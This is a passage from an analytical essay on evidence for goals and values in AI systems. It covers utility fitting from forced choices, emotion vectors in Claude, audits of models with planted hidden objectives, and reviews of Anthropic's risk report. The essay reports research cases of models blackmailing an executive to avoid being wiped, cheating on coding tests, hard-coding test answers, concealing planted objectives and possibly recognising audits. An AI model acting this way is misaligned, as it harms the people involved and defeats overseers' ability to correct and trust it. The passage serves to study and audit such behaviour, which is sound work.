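In the comments on the essay, Wentworth answered that listing and checking options is only the crudest kind of search. By search he means any procedure that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a good solution, and such a procedure can save effort by using general shortcuts. People often consider only a few dozen options, which the essay's author would not call search. The two therefore disagree partly about what "search" means, and partly about whether general problem-solving machinery beats a set of specialised habits when both must fit the same budget. Neither offers an experiment that settles the second question.

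The Sokoban agents fall between the two pictures. They extend many paths at once and cut back those that hit obstacles, while stronger paths suppress weaker ones. This resembles an efficient search, but the 2024 study found no sign that the agent assigns a value to each plan, and concluded with low confidence that it does not compare several plans and pick the best. The machinery also seems specific to moving boxes towards targets, so it doesn't meet Wentworth's definition. Sokoban is also a favourable case for search. Even on the essay's account, search may help in tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomised mazes, so these agents are weak evidence about what training favours in other tasks.

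### A wrong goal is still a goal

The essay's argument covers search but not goals in general. A thermostat has a target temperature and acts to reach it without considering alternatives. The CoinRun agent may likewise pursue the end of the level without searching. Langosco and colleagues state that their results do not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

They also propose a test for whether behaviour is goal-directed at all. It compares how probable a path is if the agent is pursuing some goal with how probable it is if the agent is following a fixed rule that links what it sees to a move. They tried the test on paths they had written themselves for a small grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a goal-directed agent had produced a path leading efficiently to the place where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random. The test would take too much computation in most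 realistic settings, and its user must first decide which goals to consider.

The first path is strong evidence of a goal, even though it would have earned little reward. A colour channel or a random seed can determine which goal an agent learns. This makes the training reward a poor guide to what the agent will pursue, but it doesn't make the agent any less likely to pursue a goal.

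## Values read from language models

Researchers had to infer the game-playing agents' goals from their movements, but they can ask a language model which of two outcomes it prefers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) put many such questions to 23 models and found each model's answers consistent enough to fit a single ranking. They concluded that language models have coherent value systems, which emerge as the models get larger. The answers are more consistent than chance, but a model could rank outcomes consistently by how pleasant they sound, without the ranking guiding anything else it does.

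### Forced choices and fitted utilities

The team used 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". In each question, they described two outcomes, labelled A and B, and asked the model which implied state of the world it would prefer. The model had to answer with one letter. The team usually asked each question ten times, put the options in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

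They then assigned each outcome a utility that fluctuates around an average μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into a probability of 0.5 and 1 into about 0.84. A fitting procedure finds the averages and variances that best match the model's answers. If the fitted utilities also predict choices that the procedure did not use, one ranking accounts for most of what the model chooses.

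The utilities predicted these held-out choices more accurately for more capable models. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, were rarer in more capable models, and the largest models had them in less than 1% of sampled triples. The team also asked open questions, such as which painting in a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Linear probes predicted the utilities from the models' activations, and were more accurate in larger models.

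### What a low cycle rate rules out

Suppose a model chose between every pair of outcomes by flipping a coin. Any three outcomes form three pairs, so there are 2³ = 8 equally likely patterns of answers. Two of these are cycles, one in each direction, so we should expect a quarter of all triples to form a cycle. The probability of finding no cycles in twenty unrelated triples would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, which is low enough to reject the coin-flip hypothesis.

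If a model always chooses the outcome whose description sounds more positive, its choices contain no cycles, since x must sound better than z whenever x sounds better than y and y sounds better than z. The same is true of a ranking by any other single property, such as the length of the description. Some error in the judgement adds few cycles. Suppose three outcomes have positivity scores of 0, 1 and 2, and each score fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.5 at every comparison. By the formula above, the model orders neighbouring outcomes correctly 92% of the time and the outer two 99.8% of the time, so about 0.8% of such triples form a cycle. A low cycle rate is therefore strong evidence against the hypothesis that the model chooses at random, but its likelihood ratio is close to 1 if the rival hypothesis is that the model judges tone.

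The decline in cycles with scale has the same weakness. Larger models make most comparisons more reliably, so they would probably rank outcomes more consistently by any property. Researchers could test this by asking the same models to rank the same 500 outcomes by how formal the wording is, or by how much each one would surprise a newspaper reader. If cycles also became rarer with scale in those rankings, the trend would reflect a growing skill at comparing descriptions.

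To map political views, Mazeika and colleagues had a single Llama model answer as more than 30 politicians and typical party members. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. One network can therefore produce many systematic rankings that can't all be its own values.

The team also ran stricter tests than checking for cycles. In more capable models, the utility of a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100, came closer to the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its results. In two-stage situations, such as working hard and then perhaps getting a promotion, the utility of each first stage roughly matched its chances of leading to a good ending. The match was much worse when the team substituted unrealistic chances, which shows that not every set of chances would fit. The models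 could still be ranking by tone, though, since things that usually lead to good outcomes also tend to sound good.

The utility probes need their own comparison because words such as "child" or "asteroid" may be enough to reveal much of an outcome's utility, as in the film-review test on random BERT models. Word identity alone would not explain why the probes improved with depth and scale, but better encoding of tone might. The probes therefore support only the claim that the models encode information about utility.

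### Order, wording and neutral answers

When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered A regardless of which option came first. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car. They interpret "always A" as a strategy that models have learned for expressing indifference, and point out that averaging over both orders makes the fitted utilities much more accurate.

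A simple bias towards the first option would produce both results. If the first option, labelled A, gets a bonus b, the model chooses it whenever μ(A) + b > μ(B), so it answers A in both orders if the two utilities differ by less than b. Averaging over the orders cancels the bonus, whether or not the bonus expresses indifference. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) estimated this bias separately for 20 models and found it was large in several.

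The most widely disputed result in *Utility Engineering* is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. To calculate such exchange rates, the team fitted a curve for each country,

U(N) = a ln N + b

where N is the number of lives saved. If two countries have the same a, their exchange rate is exp((b₁ − b₂)/a), so a small a can turn a mild preference into a large ratio. Suppose that a is 0.3 and the two variances add up to 1. A rate of ten to one then requires a utility gap of only 0.69, which means choosing the favoured country about 75% of the time when the numbers are equal. In this example the rate is so high mainly because the model responds little to the number of lives.

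In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option. Its answers favoured some countries over others, as in the original study. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose "No preference" in every comparison, and each country scored exactly 0.50.

Khan and colleagues conclude that such preferences result largely from how researchers ask. This is a fair criticism of the exchange rates, but the neutral answers are ambiguous. GPT-4o may have no real leaning, or it may have learned to say that all lives are equal while retaining a leaning that shows when it has to choose. Some practical tasks force a choice. In a study of realistic hiring decisions cited in *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), models favoured female and Black candidates without mentioning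 this in their reasoning.

The exchange rates also depend on how the options are worded. One critic reran the published code but had each option also state who would die if it were chosen. GPT-4o's exchange rates fell from 6.2 to 1.7 American lives per Japanese life and from 5.9 to 1.4 Christian lives per atheist life, although the order of the groups stayed the same. *Utility Engineering*'s first author replied that the two wordings imply different states of the world, and agreed that the models have no single utility function. He or she also said that the rates come much closer to one when models reason before they answer.

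Mazeika and colleagues had also translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, placed them after long software-engineering logs, introduced typing errors and relabelled the options. GPT-4o's utilities correlated strongly across all these versions, whereas random utilities did not. This rules out mere noise from the format as the source of the rankings. However, a ranking by tone would also survive translation and typing errors, and all the versions kept the forced choice.

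The stability that Mazeika and colleagues report is compatible with the instability that Khan and colleagues found. When outcomes range from a kayak to an asteroid impact, a correlation depends mostly on the large differences. A model can rank the kayak above the asteroid impact in every format and still change its answer about two countries. Khan and colleagues found that reversing the list of answers on a survey of public opinion, or asking for a number instead of the full text, often shifted models' responses by more than the typical difference between human populations.

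### Do the preferences affect other behaviour?

If a ranking guides action, it should predict behaviour in tasks other than the choices that revealed it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models that predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. One version of the prompt promised that, if the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking, and the other promised an outcome from the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the entries without seeing the promise.

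Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would detect the difference.

| Prompt | Compared with | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Strong appeal for effort | No appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
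| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The models' preferences had almost no effect on quality, and the interval rules out all but a small one. The appeal for effort shows that this was not because the models were already doing their best. Entries did get worse when winning would fund something harmful, so the promised outcome could affect quality. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. So an aversion that training likely rewarded affected the work, while the preferences measured by forced choices had almost no effect. But harmful text might make a model hesitant even if it isn't trying to prevent the harm.

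Similarly, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in strategic games, the preferences models stated when asked directly did not consistently account for their moves. Their answers suggested more concern for others and for the environment than their moves did. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that the size of such gaps depends on the method. When models could abstain from stating a preference, the preferences they did state matched their forced choices in context much better. When they could also abstain in context, they stayed neutral so often that the correlation fell to about zero or below.

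Preferences are better at predicting which tasks a model will take on. Wang and colleagues had models choose between two tasks and then do the one they chose. Models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as alphabetical sorting, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. This aversion measured 310 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, which corresponds to choosing an otherwise similar question about 86% of the time.

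Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences emergent because training objectives don't easily explain them. They are inferring where the preferences came from by ruling out other explanations, but they don't consider all of them. For example, they let models write whatever they liked, worked backward to questions that would elicit such text, and found that models almost always preferred to answer these "leisure" questions. However, what a model writes freely is, by definition, text it readily produces, so a model that chose the question with the most readily available answer would behave the same way. Questions that elicit equally predictable text on dull subjects would help separate the two explanations.

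The best evidence that values affect other behaviour comes from tasks in which they should make no difference. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold or, in a matched version, below it. Most models' estimates shifted to some degree towards the side that helped the cause. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and lowered its estimate to 36 million, below the 40 million threshold, while repeatedly describing its answer as honest.

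In another test, the same team asked models to pick at random between two leisure activities for a user. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked the activities they had said they preferred in a separate conversation. The team cautions that many of the biases are small, and that it developed most of the tests on Claude models.

Betley and colleagues also found, in an exploratory experiment, that models put more effort into a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This conflicts with the result of the writing competition, where favoured outcomes made no difference. Preferences may have most influence where several answers seem about equally acceptable, because a slight preference can then decide an estimate or a supposedly random choice, whereas improving an essay requires many coordinated changes.

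### Emotion vectors

Researchers can also look for evaluative structure inside a model and intervene on it. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, with a character who experiences that emotion. They then calculated an emotion vector for each word:

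v(emotion) = average activations for that emotion − average for all emotions

They also removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text, because these could influence the readings for reasons unrelated to emotion.

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. When a user reported taking Tylenol for pain, activity along the vector for "terrified" was higher for a dose of 8,000 mg than for 1,000 mg in an otherwise identical message. The difference appeared only in later layers, after the network had combined the number with its context. This is much better evidence that the network encodes a concept than a probe's success on stories full of emotional language would be.

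The team had Claude choose between all pairs of 64 activities and converted its choices into Elo scores. Activities that activated the "blissful" emotion vector tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low (−0.74). A model that ranked activities by tone would also show these correlations, so the team then steered Claude by adding emotion vectors to its activations on the words describing half of the activities. They used a strength of 0.5, meaning that the added vector was half as long as a typical activation. Adding "blissful" raised an activity's score by an average of 212 points, enough for an activity that Claude had chosen half the time to win about 77% of its comparisons. Adding "hostile" lowered the score by an average of 303 points, which would reduce the same activity's win rate to about 15%.

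Any sufficiently large change might disturb a model's choices, as the random directions did in the Sokoban experiments. Here the emotion vectors act partly as controls for one another, because all 35 were applied at the same strength and their steering effects closely followed each emotion's original correlation with the model's preferences (r = 0.85). General disturbance would not produce that pattern. It is less clear that steering changed what Claude values. Adding the "blissful" vector to the words for an activity may be much like describing the activity as blissful, and a model that ranks descriptions by tone would respond the same way. The result supports the claim that the model uses an evaluative representation, but it can't distinguish a value from a judgement of tone.

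*AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) reports that steering with sparse-autoencoder features changed the emotions expressed by Gemma and Llama chat models. The paper compares steered output with the same models' unsteered output, which doesn't show how much of the effect is specific to the chosen emotion.

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting emotional state in the Assistant, the character that Claude plays in conversation. They trained another probe on dialogues in which characters sometimes hid their feelings. It did well on similar dialogues, identifying the right emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the condition. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so the team declined to interpret it as a lasting state. The original vectors mostly track whichever emotion matters for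 the current text, including the emotions of the user and of fictional characters, so they are not the persistent, emotion-like variables that Nayebi's theorem describes.

### Pretraining, later training and behaviour

A chatbot goes through at least two kinds of training, and a structure can be incidental to one but not to the other. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text that people have written. In post-training, developers reward it for responding as a helpful assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues argue that pretraining would favour representing emotions, because a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one. The assistant then inherits these representations, even if nobody intended this, and post-training may adapt them to new purposes. The same emotion vectors apply to the Assistant, users and characters in stories, which fits this account.

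The origin of the forced-choice rankings is less certain. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping pretraining data makes the utilities of larger models more alike. But all the models they list are chat models, which developers also train towards similar standards of behaviour. Testing pretrained-only versions on the same questions, with prompts suited to models that only continue text, would help show how much post-training contributes.

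General pretraining data does not seem to be enough to make models favour their developers. Betley and colleagues found that Claude models gave a lower probability that an AI bubble would burst if the user was considering investing in Anthropic rather than OpenAI. GPT models showed no bias towards their own developer. If general pretraining data were enough, one would expect the bias in both.

A preference or an emotion-like representation can have serious effects regardless of how it arose. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude acts as an email assistant that learns it is about to be wiped and that the executive responsible is having an affair. When Sofroniew and colleagues added the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05, Claude blackmailed the executive in 72% of runs. When they added "calm" at the same strength, it never did. Both "happy" and "sad" made blackmail less common, so the effect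 doesn't depend only on whether the emotion is positive or negative.

They found a similar pattern in programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. As the strength of the "desperate" vector rose from −0.1 to +0.1, the share of runs in which Claude cheated rose from about 5% to about 70%. In one task, Claude cheated in 30% of runs without steering, 100% with the vector added, and none with it subtracted. The subtraction result is more informative because it suggests that the desperation already present in ordinary runs contributes to cheating, although a strong enough push could also suppress cheating in other ways. With the vector added, Claude's written reasoning often showed no sign of desperation. A representation that helps to predict what desperate people write can therefore lead an assistant to cheat, even if no part of its training rewarded that connection.

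## Audits of models with a deliberately planted objective

Researchers have no known answer against which to check a fitted ranking or an emotion vector, but they can create one by planting an objective in a model. One team trains the model to do something unusual and not disclose it, and other people or an AI system try to find out what it is. Because the first team knows the answer, it can measure how often each method succeeds.

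### From human teams to automated auditors

In a well-known 2025 audit, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues gave a language model the objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the way training scores a model, and trained it to conceal this. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

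Three successes in four are compatible with a true success rate between about 19% and 99%. The teams can't play again once they know the answer, so the estimate is hard to improve. The result may also depend on the objective. In another 2025 game that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed.

Later studies replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat an audit as often as necessary. For the largest study, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models by training Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one version favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

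The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained half of the models on 6,000 conversations, 3,000 of which demonstrated the behaviour, and the other half on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the assistant had shown the behaviour. They then trained every model not to confess, using a weaker method for half of them and a stronger one for the rest. After this training, all 56 models still showed their planted behaviour more than the original Llama did.

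The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the audited model, and in most runs it had one additional tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if another language model judged that any of them matched the planted behaviour. Each tool was tested in 896 runs, 16 for each audited model.

### Success rates by tool

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Planted behaviour found |
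|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Replying from a fixed opening, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

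The three most successful tools use only the audited model's input and output text. In each case, a helper model wrote many varied prompts and ran them all. When the auditor had to write its own prompts, the same techniques gave no advantage, partly because the auditor often didn't use them. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text continuation, it never tried that technique.

How the team trained a model mattered as much as which tool the auditor used. Averaged over tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time when the model had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but 22.2% of the time when it had learned from conversations and had the stronger training.

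Sheshadri and colleagues also tested five tools that use a model's activations: two forms of steering, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles (language models trained to describe activations in words), and a method that decodes the next-word prediction forming in a middle layer. For the easiest group of models, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by between 3 and 4 percentage points.

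SAEs gave little benefit in any group, though they helped with some individual models. Using chat alone, the auditor identified one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With an SAE, the auditor saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and found the bias in 8 runs. Activation oracles led to 14 successes, and two of the prompting tools led to 15 each.

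Another model faked solutions to programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The SAE found features for the format of competitive-programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. The tool listed the most active features in the model with the planted objective without comparing them to those in the original Llama, which presumably also has a feature for programming problems. Comparing the two models would show which features had become more active because of the planting. In a 2025 study, Minder and colleagues compared activations before and after additional training in this way. Sheshadri and colleagues report that this method identified the subject of the training data significantly more accurately than prompting did.

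### False alarms and clean models

These success rates give a likelihood ratio only when divided by the false-alarm rate, which is how often the same method reports an objective in a model with no planted objective.

Suppose a method detects 80% of planted objectives but also falsely reports an objective in 20% of clean models. If half of 1,000 models have a planted objective, the method correctly flags 400 of them and wrongly flags 100 clean models, so 80% of its reports are right. If only one model in twenty has a planted objective, the method correctly flags 40 of the 50 but wrongly flags 190 of the 950 clean models, so only 40 of its 230 reports, or about 17%, are right. The likelihood ratio is 4 in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the starting odds.

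At the lower base rate of 5%, the likelihood ratio would have to be 19 for half of the reports to be right, so a method that finds 80% of objectives would need a false-alarm rate of about 4%. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 70 clean models with no false alarms, which is more models than AuditBench contains in total.

The main AuditBench results include no clean models, so they don't give a false-alarm rate. The auditor was instructed to identify the planted behaviour and had to make ten guesses, so the same procedure would always produce ten wrong answers on a clean model. Measuring false alarms would require letting the auditor report that it found no planted behaviour.

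Ten guesses also make it easier to succeed by luck. If each guess had an independent 4% chance of matching the planted behaviour, about a third of runs would succeed without any evidence from the model. The real chance is unknown, but some of the 14 behaviours, such as flattering users and deferring to them when they are wrong, are common complaints about chatbots. Luck can't explain the differences between tools, because a fixed list of common complaints would do equally well with all of them. But luck could account for part of the 35.5% the auditor achieved with chat alone. To measure that part, one could run the auditor on the original Llama and count how often its guesses match each of the 14 behaviours.

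The tool that steered models towards honesty produced false leads. Steered models often admitted to misbehaviour they did not exhibit, and the auditor spent time investigating it. A confession under steering is therefore weak evidence of misbehaviour unless models without a planted objective confess less often under the same steering.

The best clean model, meaning one with no planted objective, would play the same fictional assistant and get the same training against confessing, but all of its training conversations would be ordinary. Someone would still have to decide what counts as a false alarm, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the original Llama's own quirks, and an auditor may report a real problem that nobody planted.

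### Would an unplanned objective be as easy to find?

Training rewarded the planted behaviours directly, whereas the CoinRun agent's tendency to run right was a by-product of where the coins were. Planted behaviours are probably easier to read from a model. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that additional training on a narrow subject changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. An objective that emerged gradually during ordinary training might be spread more widely. It would also be harder to isolate by comparing the model before and after training, because the model would have learned many other things over the same period.

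The way an objective is planted can also make it easier to find. Text continuation succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. These models had been trained on thousands of descriptions of their own behaviour, and may reproduce something similar when continuing raw text. Training documents are unlikely to describe a goal that the developers never noticed, so models that learned from demonstrations are a closer comparison for such goals. When these models had the stronger training against confession, none of the 12 tools improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 did worse.

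On the other hand, the team had trained every planted model to resist questioning, and a model that acquires an objective as a by-product may have had no such training. The auditor reliably found flattery and self-promotion through conversation because the models displayed them in ordinary replies. Anyone who moved the coin could also see the CoinRun agent's preference. An unplanned objective could therefore be easier to find from behaviour than these planted ones, provided the auditor tries a situation where it affects what the model does.

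The first argument gives reason to expect tools that read activations to do worse on unplanned objectives than on planted ones, where they had only a small advantage. The second gives some reason to expect behavioural tests to do better, but it fails if a model has learned to conceal its objective without anyone training it to. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which of their training methods best matches the difficulty of auditing future models, and they recommend testing tools on many kinds of model.

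Researchers could narrow the gap by creating a model whose objective is known but arose as a by-product of training. They could reward a language model in situations where two goals always agree, as with the green exits in the maze, so that training does not specifically reward one over the other. They could then test the model where the goals differ to see which one it had learned. Auditors who had not seen that test would try to identify the goal from the model's activations.

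### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers audit their own models, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing alongside fixed tests and monitoring. A developer usually hopes to show that a model has no dangerous objective, but a negative result is weaker evidence the more objectives the method misses. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of having a hidden objective, and the audit method never raises a false alarm. If the method detects 86.6% of hidden objectives, a negative result lowers that chance to about 0.7%. If it detects 22.2%, the average for the hardest AuditBench models, a negative result lowers the chance only to about 4%.

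Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that its models are very unlikely to be severely misaligned across a wide range of situations without its knowledge. It bases this on its experience with earlier models, its experience with training deliberately designed to go wrong, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. The second of these depends on the same inference from planted to unplanned misalignment.

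METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

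Evidence from inside the models seems to have played a small part in the case that METR reviewed, even though Anthropic defines misalignment in terms of internals. Its definition, which the AI commentator Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, counts a particular computation in a model as misaligned if it could affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object. Anthropic adds that such an understanding might require interpretability tools that don't yet exist.

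Without such tools, much of the argument depends on a claim that the models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they do. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. The evidence Mowshowitz lists for it is mainly behavioural. In tests, the models were bad at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning and at disguising their actions. Mowshowitz objects that a model with strong hidden abilities might also recognise the tests, but grants that other evidence in the report is somewhat reassuring.

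METR (2026) had raised a related concern in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It mainly disagreed about the alignment assessment's sensitivity, the share of misaligned models it would catch, because the model might have recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's August report lists the same possibility among its limitations. Mowshowitz argues that this would weaken the assessment most for dangerously misaligned models, since they have the most reason to behave well under test. Success rates from models with planted objectives would then be too optimistic for dangerously misaligned models, unless the models with planted objectives also learned to recognise an audit.
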